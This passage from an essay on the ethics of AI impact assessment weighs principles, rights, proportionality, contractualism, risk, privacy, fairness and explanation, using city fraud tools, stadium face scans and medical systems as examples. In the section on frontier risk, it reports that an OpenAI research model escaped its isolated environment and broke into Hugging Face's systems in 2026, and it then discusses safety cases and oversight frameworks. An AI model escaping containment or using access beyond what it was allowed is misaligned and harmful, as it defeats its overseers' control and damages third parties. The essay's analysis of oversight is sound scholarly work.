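Mittelstadt's proposed remedies include binding accountability structures and licences for developers of high-risk systems, such as face recognition for the police. The EU AI Act has since imposed binding duties on some providers and deployers, but it does not give developers a duty of loyalty to the people their systems are used to assess, comparable to a doctor's duty to patients.

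### When principles conflict

Suppose the city wants to know whether its fraud tool wrongly flags ethnic minorities more often than other claimants. To find out, it needs to know claimants' ethnicity, which it has never recorded and which some of them would rather not disclose. Fairness is a reason to collect the data, but doing so conflicts with privacy, and principlists have no agreed ranking of the two that settles whether the city should collect it.

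Specifying the principles more precisely can remove part of the conflict. An outside statistician could ask for volunteers, use their answers only to test the tool, and then delete the answers. But if too few people volunteer for a reliable test, the city has to decide whether to compel the rest to answer.

Shea argues that nobody can weigh principles against each other without a theory of what is good for people. In his view, one principle outweighs another because the goods and evils at stake are more important, and "benefit" and "harm" have no definite content until someone says what makes a life go better or worse. If he is right, then in the hardest cases a principlist faces the same questions about well-being as an assessor who judges AI by its effects.

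Principlists can answer that a complete ranking of principles would be a mistake. *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* considers the idea that no code of rules can capture all of morality, and what it would mean for a theory with several non-absolute principles. The city's case makes the idea plausible. If privacy always came first, the city could not run even a small compulsory survey to uncover severe discrimination, but if fairness always did, it could force 20,000 households to disclose their ethnicity to investigate a trivial gap. Officials do better to judge the case and publish their reasons, though they may still favour themselves, as Annoni worried.

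### What a right is

Courts have long experience of settling conflicts involving human rights. In the central kind of right, one party owes a duty to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with a rich person's duty to give to charity, which she owes to no one in particular, so she may do wrong by giving nothing but does not wrong any specific person. Someone who breaks a promise wrongs the person he made it to and normally owes her an apology or compensation.

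Philosophers have two main theories of what rights do for the people who have them. According to the will theory, a right gives its holder control over somebody else's duty. Suppose police want to scan the faces of everyone entering a football stadium. A fan with a right against being scanned can waive it by choosing the face recognition lane, or hold the police to their duty by refusing. The will theory therefore explains why consent matters. But a seven-year-old cannot exercise such control, so on this theory she has no right, which most people find hard to believe.

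According to the interest theory, rights serve their holders' interests. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that a person has a right when, other things being equal, some aspect of her well-being is a sufficient reason to put somebody else under a duty. On this view, the child at the gate has a right not to be tracked if her interest in not being tracked is important enough. But some rights seem to need more than the holder's interest to justify them. Raz himself said that journalists may protect their sources because the public needs an independent press.

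The interest theory grounds each right in one person's well-being, whereas other theories concerned with well-being usually add up effects across people. Suppose the scan saves each of 40,000 fans two minutes. If the child's interest were simply added to the total, enough saved minutes would outweigh it. But if her interest puts the police under a duty, saving time is the wrong kind of reason to break that duty. Ronald Dworkin expressed this by calling rights "trumps" over ordinary social aims. A right can still give way to something serious enough, such as a threat to life.

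An assessor needs facts to apply either theory. Under the interest theory, she has to know how scanning affects people before she can say whether they have a right against it. Under the will theory, she has to know whether fans could really refuse, because a fan who accepts the scan has hardly made a free choice if the other lane takes an hour.

### Proportionality at the stadium gate

Courts use the proportionality test to decide whether a reason is serious enough to justify interfering with a right. In *Human rights in AI impact assessment*, Skoric, Sileno and Ghebreab describe a three-part version: whether there is an interference, whether it has a basis in law, and whether it is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate ground. Lawyers often divide the last part into four steps.

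In a hypothetical example, 30 people whom a court has banned for violence try to get in among 40,000 spectators at each match. The scan identifies 27 of them. It also wrongly identifies one in every thousand other spectators as banned, so police stop about 40 innocent fans.

1. *Legitimate aim.* Preventing violence qualifies, but helping sponsors to recognise rich customers does not. If the police want to keep the images for another purpose, they must justify that purpose separately.

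2. *Suitability.* The scan has to contribute to the aim. Catching 27 of 30 banned people looks like success, but if they simply fight in the street outside, the scan may prevent no violence at all.

3. *Necessity.* The police must use the least intrusive measure that works about as well. If officers who know the banned fans by sight would catch only 12, that is no real alternative. If checking photo identity cards against named tickets would catch 26, the scan fails this step, even if its benefits exceed its costs. Suppose, though, that the card checks would create dangerous crowding at the gates. The scan then passes.

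4. *Balance.* The gain must justify the interference. On one side are 40,000 face scans, about 40 wrongful stops and the fans who stay at home to avoid being scanned. On the other are the injuries that the scan prevents. If the banned fans used to cause one bruise a season, the scan is disproportionate. If they stabbed people, it may be justified, especially if the police delete every non-matching image at once and an officer checks each match before stopping anyone.

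Every step except the first depends heavily on evidence about effects. The fourth resembles ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but the test differs from it in three important ways. The police have to justify the scan, and fans don't have to prove that it harms them. The test excludes illegitimate kinds of benefit. And a measure whose benefits outweigh its harms still fails if a less intrusive one would achieve the same aim.

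Skoric and colleagues recommend human rights for AI assessment partly because nearly every country has accepted the main treaties and courts have already worked out how to apply them. They expect this to leave less room for disputes that set one person's ethics against another's, which is an advantage over a company's own list of principles. But past rulings cannot settle how to weigh stabbings against face scans, and judges disagree at the fourth step too. Institutions also don't apply the method automatically. When Skoric and colleagues interviewed 15 people working on AI in Dutch public institutions, most of the projects had no clear official process for assessing impact.

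### Who should bear a system's errors

Contractualists derive duties from what people can justify to one another. In T. M. Scanlon's 1998 version, an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. To apply the test, we compare the objection of each person a proposed principle would burden with the strongest objection anyone would have to the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* stresses that people may object only on their own behalf. Many small complaints therefore cannot combine to outweigh a serious one.

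A contractualist compares complaints individually. A family that would lose its home has a stronger complaint than any household that would miss out on saving an hour of paperwork, however many such households there are. The contractualist can therefore justify a limit on how badly any family may fare without appealing to total benefit.

How a system distributes its errors also matters. Suppose two versions of the tool each wrongly stop payments to 400 honest households for six weeks. One errs more or less at random, while the other mostly flags people with foreign names. The waits are equally long, but people flagged by the second version can also object that the city treated their origin as a reason to suspect them. An assessor who counted only weeks without rent money would miss this complaint.

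In 1971 John Rawls asked which principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. He meant this for a society's basic institutions, but a council can also use it to decide who should bear an AI system's errors. Suppose one way of running the fraud checks makes 100 honest families wait ten weeks for their money, and another makes 400 wait three weeks. The first causes 1,000 family-weeks of waiting and the second 1,200. The economist John Harsanyi argued that a rational person behind the veil would choose the best average result, which here is the first option. Rawls thought she would protect herself against the worst position, and so choose the second. Scanlon's test also favours the second, because a family that waits ten weeks has a stronger complaint than one that waits three.

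Risk makes the contractualist's answer less clear. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* discusses how Scanlon's theory should treat the risks that a society imposes on its members. On the ex ante view, we ask whether a household could object before the tool starts. It might accept a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing its home in return for the time it saves, much as people accept the risks of driving. On the ex post view, we imagine the outcome and ask whether an evicted family could object. The first view may permit the tool and the second may forbid it, along with many building projects on which somebody is likely to die. But the ex ante view can rule out an AI tool too, because the chances are rarely equal. If a household with five past addresses has a 1 in 50 chance of eviction, it can reject the tool. To find this out, the city has to know the error rates for different kinds of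 household.

Another objection is that the number of people harmed should sometimes count. If one tool would wrongly evict a single family and another would evict a hundred, comparing families one at a time produces a tie. Suikkanen's *Contractualism* lists this problem among the main objections to the theory. Scanlon replied that, when the individual losses are equal, each extra family could complain that the city had given its presence no weight. This gives the right answer, but critics suspect that it reintroduces adding up losses across families.

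### Harms that wrong nobody in particular

Rights set a minimum. A hospital could buy a diagnostic system that violates nobody's rights but helps hardly anyone, and a rights assessment would not identify a problem. Such an assessment can also miss widespread harms. Suppose face recognition in stadiums, stations and shops makes two million people slightly less willing to join a protest. The city's public life may be much worse as a result, but perhaps no individual has lost enough to put anyone under a duty on Raz's definition, and Scanlon's test does not allow their complaints to be added together.

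Raz holds that the public's need for a free press helps to justify a journalist's right. Defenders of rights can argue similarly that everyone's interest in free assembly may help to justify each fan's right to go unrecognised. The philosopher Frances Kamm objects that Raz's definition requires a right to rest on the holder's own interest, and a right justified this way no longer does. Even if she is correct, her objection is more a problem for Raz's definition than for the right.

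They can also accept that rights are only part of morality. Scanlon says his own theory covers only one part, what people owe to one another. A city may have a duty to protect its public life that it does not owe to any single resident, just as the rich have a duty to give to charity that they do not owe to any particular person. Principlists would put such a duty under beneficence. Whichever reply the city accepts, it would have to find out whether people had stopped going to protests and whether the cameras were the reason.

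## What grounds safety and privacy

Safety seems to be the criterion best explained by a system's effects. An unsafe system may injure or kill people, and we can object to that without a theory of rights. But assessors usually judge a system before it has hurt anyone, so they are judging a risk, and exposing someone to a risk may wrong her even if she comes to no harm. Privacy raises a similar problem, because keeping a file on someone may wrong her even if nobody reads it for years.

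### Whether a risk can wrong someone it never harms

Professional risk analysts usually treat risk as the probability of a bad event multiplied by its severity, as Hansson explains in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004). If they measure severity in deaths, a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that kills 50 people comes to 0.05 expected deaths. A 1 in 10 chance of an accident that kills one person comes to 0.1, so it counts as the greater risk.

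On this definition, safety depends only on effects. In *Probability, Normalcy and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, Smith starts from a case the definition does not seem to cover. A man puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at his sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and the neighbour never finds out. The neighbour's life is unchanged, yet most people would say the man violated his neighbour's rights. No amount of fun could justify the act, a bystander could have used force to stop it, and a court could punish it.

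It is hard to say which right this was. If people have a right against any risk of death from others, we infringe it whenever we make toast, because a toaster fire could kill a neighbour. If the right covers only risks above 1 in 500,000, the man can stay under the limit by picking his revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which is loaded. A limit also gives odd results when many people share a risk. In an example Smith borrows from the philosopher David McCarthy, someone can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, which gives one neighbour a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm, or in a river, which gives each of a million people a 1 in a million chance. If the limit lies between those figures, only dumping it in the pond violates anyone's right, although dumping it in the river has about a 63% chance of harming at least one person.

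McCarthy concludes that every risk we impose on others infringes a right, but that good enough reasons can justify the infringement. Smith objects that such a right cannot be worth much if wanting toast is reason enough to infringe it. He suggests asking how much explanation the harm would need. If a neighbour died because someone used a toaster, people would look for a cause such as a faulty wire or a gas leak. If he died in a game of Russian roulette, his death would need no such explanation, however many revolvers were used. On this view, the cause of an AI system's errors would matter as well as their frequency. A chatbot that recommends a fatal dose once in a million answers because it picks its words partly by chance is like the roulette, while one that does so only when somebody has corrupted the hospital's database is like the toaster.

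The legal philosopher John Oberdiek has tried to explain what the sleeping neighbour loses. According to Rowe's *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm*, Oberdiek thinks that people need enough safe options to plan their own lives, and that a risk can take some of those options away. He compares imposing a risk to laying traps where somebody might walk. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, argues that this does not adequately explain how risk reduces autonomy. The neighbour, for example, wakes up able to do everything he could do the night before.

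The 2021 article *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm* uses "Harm View" for the position that imposing a risk is wrong because the risk is itself harmful. If this view is right, being safe is part of a good life, so safety is partly constitutive. If it is wrong but the neighbour still has a complaint, the man owed him a duty that does not depend on any effect on the neighbour's life.

### Three rules for acceptable risk

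Assessors cannot forbid all risk, so they need a rule for how much to accept. Suppose ten people die each year in a region of 100,000 because ambulances arrive late. The region is considering AI software that ranks emergency calls by urgency, and it could run the software in three ways.

| Arrangement | Highest yearly risk to any resident | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| No software | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
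| Full: the software ranks every call | 1 in 500 | 6 |
| Cautious: staff also recheck the calls it ranks low | 1 in 12,500 | 8 |
| Sign-up: it ranks calls only from people who have joined | 1 in 10,000 | 9 |

Under the full arrangement, the software often misunderstands 1,000 residents with speech impairments. Two of them die each year, compared with four of the other 99,000 residents. Rechecking removes this difference in death rates but slows everything down. Under the sign-up arrangement, 20,000 people join and halve their own risk.

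A region that minimises expected harm chooses the full arrangement. If no person's risk may exceed 1 in 10,000, that arrangement is ruled out, and the cautious one saves the most lives among those left. If people must agree before they are exposed to the software's errors, only the sign-up arrangement is allowed, and three more people die each year than under the full one. The consent rule also favours the status quo, since no resident ever agreed to the errors of human dispatchers.

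Hansson gives an example in which the conflict is sharper. Gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only qualified repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 10, so minimising expected harm means sending the repairman. A ceiling of 1 in 10,000 on each person's risk of death rules out both options. Under a consent rule the repairman may volunteer, but the manager has no time to ask the neighbours. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse to send the repairman, because sending him would be unfair and infringe his rights.

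Ceilings are also difficult to check. According to Hansson, the usual proposals for lethal risks are 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, but the fact that people accept these levels does not make them acceptable. Epidemiologists can reliably detect an increase in a disease only if it is about 10% or more, so for a disease that kills one person in ten, an added risk of 1 in 100 may go unnoticed. In the region, an annual risk of 1 in 10,000 among the 1,000 residents with speech impairments would mean one death a decade on average, so the region could not confirm that it was meeting the ceiling by counting deaths.

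Consent works best when a risk falls only on people who choose it. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a 2024 paper, considers AI assistants that invest money for their users, and suggests that users who pick a risk profile from a menu take some responsibility for the risk. But people don't choose the risks they face from other people's cars and heating. Hansson argues that if everyone could veto such risks, we would all block one another's activities.

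Hansson's own proposal starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, which can be overridden only if the risk is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving can meet this condition, because most of the people whom traffic endangers also benefit from it. The full arrangement does not, because residents with speech impairments face twenty times their old risk so that others can be safer. Hansson calls the rule preliminary, and much depends on what counts as "equitable".

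### Enormous harms with disputed odds

Minimising expected harm makes most sense when there are many similar events, because the actual harm is then likely to be close to the expected harm. If compulsory seat belts cut expected road deaths from 400 to 300 a year, about 100 fewer people will actually die each year. Hansson points out that this averaging does not happen with a nuclear war. Some researchers fear that advanced AI could cause a disaster on that scale.

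Suppose a model might kill all eight billion people. The expected number of deaths is 80 million if the probability is 1 in 100, but eight if it is 1 in a billion. The verdict depends almost entirely on whose estimate the assessor believes, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a 2026 review, finds no stable scientific consensus on managing the risks of the most capable, or "frontier", models. A ceiling on each person's risk doesn't help much either. The usual ceilings would allow a 1 in a million chance of killing everyone, because they don't take into account that nobody would survive to learn from the mistake.

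Developers still have to decide whether the risk left after their safeguards, called residual risk, is acceptable. Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires this for high-risk systems. Companies in aviation and nuclear power use a safety case to argue that their residual risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, describes safety cases as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". OpenAI wants structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but regards full safety cases as an aspiration. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a 2026 paper, supports borrowing from such industries because a frontier system's failure could kill people in some uses.

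OpenAI had reason to tighten its rules after July 2026, when one of its research models escaped its isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. An internal Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions, and a board committee oversees them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting that framework in August, but the November document still leaves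 the decision inside the company.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* bases safety decisions on the scale and probability of harm, whether the safeguards are sufficient, and a safety margin. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, but it gives no acceptable probability for such an event. It uses a "holistic judgment" of the evidence to decide whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. This approach is closest to the expected-harm rule, but without that rule's numbers. OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule that out, which works well when the odds are disputed.

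In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) distinguishes the people exposed to a risk from those who benefit from it and those who make decisions about it. OpenAI, for example, makes the decisions and stands to benefit, but a disaster could harm people who have never used its products. The 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) judged users and other affected people the most vulnerable to AI risks. They rated developers moderately vulnerable, mainly to lawsuits, regulators and damage to their reputations.

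OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four organisations, including Apollo Research and METR, would independently evaluate the company's models and safeguards. These evaluators may correct OpenAI's estimate of a risk, but even a perfect estimate does not give anyone permission to impose that risk. Hansson describes a similar disagreement over nuclear power, whose supporters stress how small the risk is while its opponents object to the act of risking a catastrophe. A safety case addresses the size of the risk. Elected legislatures have a better claim than a company to decide whether imposing it is acceptable, though no parliament can consent on behalf of people abroad.

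These duties about risk still depend on possible harm. If the revolver could never have fired, the sleeping neighbour might resent the insult, but he could not complain about his safety. The instrumental relation therefore fits safety best, since we want systems to be safe so that people stay alive and well. But that relation does not determine who may endanger whom, or by how much. Those questions concern what people owe one another, and they remain even after the danger has passed.

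### What privacy protects

Many people would object on privacy grounds to an official who read a claimant's bank records without authority, even if no harm could ever have followed. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, a 2022 proposal, extends the safety case to ethical harms but leaves open how much risk of a privacy invasion is tolerable. To decide that, an assessor needs to know what people lose when their privacy is invaded.

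In 1975 the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that the right to privacy reduces to other rights, mostly rights over one's body and one's property. On her account, a man who uses an X-ray device to look at a picture in his neighbour's safe violates the neighbour's right that others not look at his property. A man who amplifies a couple's quiet quarrel so that he can hear it violates their right not to be listened to. Thomson thought we could explain each of these rights without mentioning privacy. T. M. Scanlon replied that the rights have a common basis in people's interest in being free from certain intrusions, and that ownership only helps to mark their boundaries.

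Thomson held that nobody violates a person's privacy simply by knowing something about them, so whether there is a violation depends on how the knower found out. This has an awkward consequence for AI. Suppose a supermarket's software infers that a customer is pregnant from lawfully kept records of her purchases. The shop has not looked into her home or touched her property, so it is hard to say which right it has violated on Thomson's account.

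On the control view, which Alan Westin set out in an influential form in 1967, privacy is the ability to decide what others learn about us. This easily explains the supermarket case, because the customer never chose to reveal her pregnancy. But people can lose control without losing privacy. Thomson imagined a neighbour who invents a device that can see through walls but has not yet pointed it at anyone's house. The people next door can no longer control who sees them, but nobody has looked. Their privacy is at risk, much as the sleeping man's life was. People may also be unable to use the control they have. A claimant who needs her rent money can hardly refuse the city's request for her records.

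Under Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity, information should flow according to the norms of the setting it comes from. To describe a flow, an assessor identifies the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the terms on which it passes. If a patient tells her doctor in confidence how much she drinks, he may tell a liver specialist, but he would break the norms of medicine by telling her employer, even though the information is the same. A water company reads meters to send bills, so it breaks the norms of that setting if it passes the readings to the city's fraud tool. In 2020, a Dutch court stopped SyRI, a government system that linked records in this way.

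Existing norms can be bad. For a long time, the idea that family life was private helped violent husbands avoid the police. Nissenbaum therefore treats a break with the norms as a reason to demand a justification. The assessor then asks how the new flow of information affects people's interests, whether it respects values such as freedom and fairness, and whether it serves the purposes of the setting. A hospital that starts sharing scans with cancer researchers might pass this test. An assessor can use contextual integrity to identify which flows need justification, but she has to rely partly on a flow's effects to decide whether it is justified.

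### A false record that nobody sent

American courts often dismiss privacy cases because the people suing cannot show harm. In response, Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove listed seven kinds of harm in *Privacy Harms* (2022): physical, economic, reputational, psychological, discrimination, relationship and autonomy harms. A stalker who finds someone's address may do physical harm, and an identity thief does economic harm. Someone who stops reading about her illness online because she fears being watched loses some autonomy. Most of the list fits the instrumental view. Harms to relationships and autonomy can also be constitutive, since being able to confide in one person and not another is part of friendship.

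The US Supreme Court took a narrower view of harm in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). In 2011, a California car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because a report from TransUnion, a credit reporting company, flagged his name as a possible match with a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts, and a jury awarded each of them about $7,300. During the seven months the case covered, TransUnion had sent businesses the reports of 1,853 of these people, while the alerts on the other 6,332 had stayed in its files.

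By five votes to four, the Court held that only the 1,853 people whose files had been sent out could claim damages for the false alerts. Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared the unsent files to an insulting letter left in its writer's desk drawer. He also rejected the argument that the risk of a file being sent was harm enough, reasoning that a woman who drives home safely ahead of a reckless driver cannot sue the driver for damages. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, arguing that Congress had told TransUnion to take reasonable care over the accuracy of each person's file. In his view, the company owed that duty to every individual, so breaking it gave each of them a right to sue.

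The majority looked for an effect on people's lives and Thomas looked for a duty owed to them, but the ruling does not settle what an assessor should do, because it concerned who could sue for damages in federal court. The majority did not find the name matching acceptable. Even an assessor who cared only about effects would have rejected it, because TransUnion sent out 23% of the files in seven months, which put anyone with a false alert at substantial risk. If nobody could ever have read or used the alerts, it is hard to see what serious complaint would remain.

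When a city official reads a claimant's bank records, the reading is itself the intrusion. If privacy mattered only as part of a good life, getting her rent money three weeks earlier could make up for that intrusion. Most people would think the city had no business making that trade without asking her. A defender of this constitutive view can reply that making such decisions for herself is also part of a good life, but a larger benefit could still make up for the intrusion. The independent relation, in which privacy matters apart from its contribution to a good life, therefore fits best, even though leaks and false records matter mainly for what they do to people.

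## What grounds fairness, transparency and accountability

To complain of unfairness, a claimant usually has to compare herself with other people and say why the difference matters. She doesn't need that comparison to object that a building is unsafe or that an official read her bank records. Philosophers have offered several reasons why such differences matter, and an assessor has to collect different evidence for each.

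### Four reasons to object to a difference

Suppose the city's fraud tool wrongly flags 2% of honest claimants in the north of the city and 1% in the south.

The gap may be a sign of wrongful discrimination, treating people worse because they belong to a group, such as people of foreign origin. On this ground the gap would be unfair if the tool used a northern address as a stand-in for foreign origin, but it is not unfair in itself. Philosophers disagree about what makes discrimination wrong. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen has defended the view that it is wrong because it harms its victims. Deborah Hellman argues that it is wrong when it demeans them, whether or not it leaves them worse off.

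Luck egalitarians have a different objection. *Luck egalitarianism and prioritarianism* (Arneson, 2000) describes their aim as removing, as far as possible, the effects of bad luck that people did not bring on themselves. If northern claimants score higher because their landlords keep selling up and forcing them out, the tool adds to their bad luck. The objection is weaker for someone who moves often by choice. An assessor would therefore have to find out why people moved, which may mean asking intrusive questions.

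Elizabeth Anderson (1999), in *What is the Point of Equality?*, argued that luck egalitarians had mistaken the purpose of equality. She thought they insulted some people by compensating them for being inferior, and abandoned others whose hardship resulted from their own choices. Under her relational alternative, which she calls democratic equality, people live as equals and nobody dominates or looks down on anyone else. An assessor who follows Anderson would ask whether northern residents have to prove their honesty to officials in ways that southern residents never do.

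On the priority view, which Derek Parfit set out, a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is. The city should then worry most about wrongly flagging families with no savings, wherever they live. Their losses would matter just as much if nobody else were better off, so this view doesn't depend on comparing them with others.

### Equality that helps nobody

If equality between groups were all that mattered, the city could improve its tool by wrongly flagging another 1% of honest claimants in the south, even though nobody in the north would gain anything. Philosophers call this levelling down. According to the levelling-down objection, a change that makes some people worse off and nobody better off is not an improvement in any respect.

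Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that developers often level down without meaning to. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. To add invented numbers to their example, suppose 100 people in each group will develop the disease, and the system identifies 80 of the white patients and 60 of the Black patients. The developers change its least confident "low risk" predictions for Black patients to "high risk". The system then identifies 70 of the Black patients but also causes more unnecessary scans, and the developers decide that any further change would cause too many.

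A gap of ten patients remains. The developers can close it by changing some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk", until the system identifies only 70 in that group too. A fairness measure that records only the gap would then show a perfect result, although the system would miss ten more people with cancer and no Black patient would be better off.

Developers end up making one group worse off because they usually look for the most accurate model that also satisfies a rule about equality. Changing uncertain predictions reduces accuracy only a little, so developers lose the least accuracy by closing a gap with changes to uncertain predictions in both groups, in opposite directions. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In both cases the software improved results for the group doing worse and reduced them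 for the group doing better. Standard reports give only the difference between the groups, so a user could not have seen which group's results had got worse.

The proposed remedy is to set a minimum for every group. If the system had to identify at least 70% of future cancers in each group, the developers would have no reason to change the predictions for white patients. This typically reduces accuracy more than standard methods do for the same degree of equality. Somebody also has to choose the minimum, and whether it should be 70% or 75% depends on how bad an unnecessary scan is compared with a missed cancer.

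The objection has less force when a fixed amount has to be shared out. The city can examine only 500 claims a month, so if it flags fewer people in the north, it will flag more in the south. Northern claimants do gain from this, so it is redistribution. Such a change can also create a new problem, as Amsterdam found when it tried to correct the bias in a welfare fraud model.

Most egalitarians reply that they never thought only equality mattered. They can say that the levelled-down cancer system is better in one respect and much worse overall. Their critics ask how it can be better in any respect if it is better for nobody. Thomas Christiano and Will Braynen avoid this question by revising the principle. As Mittelstadt and colleagues report, the two hold that a proper principle of equality itself implies that it is better for everyone to be better off than for everyone to be worse off.

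Relational egalitarians can add that levelling down sometimes changes how people relate to one another. Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools rather than let Black and white residents swim together, and in 1971 the US Supreme Court allowed it. The closure left everyone equally without public pools, but Black residents could see from it that the city would rather have none than share them. By contrast, when Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone during a legal dispute over same-sex marriage, gay and lesbian residents understood this as support. Mittelstadt and colleagues think a developer might, in the same spirit, temporarily reduce a system's performance for its best-served customers, so that the company has to fix it for the others before selling it. They doubt that many cases of levelling down in machine learning can be justified this way, since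 few developers notice that they are doing it.

### What unequal error rates show

Developers can choose from many statistical criteria of fairness, but no system can meet all of them unless base rates are equal or its predictions are perfect. Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* considers eleven such criteria and argues that at most one is a requirement of fairness.

In his argument, each person gets a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and goes at random to one of two rooms. The algorithm predicts heads if the labelled chance is above one half. In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and eight have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, ten have coins labelled 0.6 and ten have coins labelled 0.4. In this example, the share of coins that land heads in each group exactly matches the label.

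| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| "Tails" people wrongly predicted to be heads | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| "Heads" people wrongly predicted to be tails | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Predictions of heads that come true | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |

The algorithm ignores the rooms, uses the only relevant fact and predicts as well as anyone could, so it seems perfectly fair. Yet its error rates differ between the rooms, even though the base rates are the same, because the coins in room B are harder to predict. Calibration is the only fairness criterion that this case doesn't rule out. It requires, for example, that a score of 0.6 mean a 60% chance in every group.

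Hedden accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness, such as a system's reliance on a stand-in for race. He also accepts that a fair prediction can contribute to an unfair decision or reflect an unfair society. He denies only that the inequality itself is unfair to anyone because of their group.

Critics have disputed both the argument's rejection of most statistical criteria and its exception for calibration. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a reply by Hertweck and three colleagues, who point out that each coin carries its own label, whereas most systems predict what one person will do from data about other people who resemble her. The rejected criteria may therefore still matter for predictions about people. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, doubts the calibration criterion too, because we do not usually think that a lack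 of calibration makes ordinary hiring unfair. Calibration also depends on which groups the assessor checks. A score can mean the same for men and women, and the same for northerners and southerners, but something different for northern women.

The coin example shows that an assessor cannot infer unfairness from error rates alone. But in that example, a wrong prediction has little effect on the person holding the coin. If the people in room B lost their rent money whenever the algorithm made a mistake, and the rest of the city already looked down on them, Anderson would object to how the city used the algorithm, even if its predictions were fair.

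Of the three ways a criterion can relate to human lives, the constitutive relation fits fairness best. Living as an equal among one's neighbours is part of a good life, and if officials always suspect a resident, she lacks that equality even when her money arrives on time. This explains why ten extra missed cancers are no gain for anyone, and why closing the pools was an insult. But it doesn't explain every case. Suppose the tool adds points for a foreign name, but the city would have flagged the same 500 households anyway. Nobody's life changes and nobody finds out, yet the city has wronged the people with foreign names, and paying them a little extra would not make it permissible to continue. To that extent, the duty not to discriminate does not depend on the effects of discrimination.

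### Explanation and the unexplained diagnosis

In 2009 Matteo Turilli and Luciano Floridi argued that transparency is a "pro-ethical" condition rather than an ethical principle in its own right, because it can enable or impair other values. If a city publishes how its fraud tool scores claims, claimants can appeal more effectively, but publishing the bank records behind the scores would violate their privacy. On this view, "more transparency" is not a sensible aim until somebody specifies which information should go to whom, and what they will do with it.

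In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh defends the stronger claim that people have a right to an explanation when institutions they cannot avoid make decisions that seriously affect their prospects. On her account, a right must protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose only burdens that are tolerable to everyone.

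She calls this interest "informed self-advocacy". People need to be able to influence the rules, plan their lives around them, and challenge mistakes. Washington, D.C., dismissed teachers partly because of scores from a complex and secret model, and the teachers could find nobody to explain the scores. A teacher in that position cannot improve her score or show that it is wrong.

Vredenburgh argues that people usually need only the general rule behind a decision and the reasons for it. This is her reply to the worry that a true explanation of a complex system will be too hard for most people to follow, while a simple one will be false or useless. Her example is an Australian system for finding people who had been overpaid benefits, which spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year. If someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then lost her job, the system would calculate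 that she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she was rightly claiming benefits, and would send her a demand for money she did not owe. Once she knows the rule, she can see the mistake without being told any details of her own case. Vredenburgh adds that people should have free access to experts who can help them, much as a caseworker can tell someone which signature is missing from a form.

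A medical case challenges both views. The philosopher Alex John London, who wrote *Beneficent Intelligence* with Hoda Heidari, argued in 2019 that doctors should not prefer an explainable system to a more accurate one merely because they can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anybody knew how it worked, and they still do not fully understand why lithium steadies people's moods. They rely on trials that show the drugs work. If an unexplainable system detects 90 of every 100 tumours and an explainable one detects 80, choosing the explainable one means missing ten more tumours in every 100.

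Turilli and Floridi's view handles this case well because the hospital can ask what an explanation would be for. If the aim is safety, a good trial may provide better evidence than an explanation. If the aim is consent, the patient mainly needs to know how often the system is wrong for people like her. Explanations sometimes reveal dangers that don't show up in accuracy figures. In the 1990s, researchers found that a model had learned to treat asthma as a sign of low risk in pneumonia patients. Hospitals had been giving pneumonia patients with asthma intensive care, so fewer of them died. A doctor who could read the model's rule would spot the problem at once, but she would be using the explanation as a safety check.

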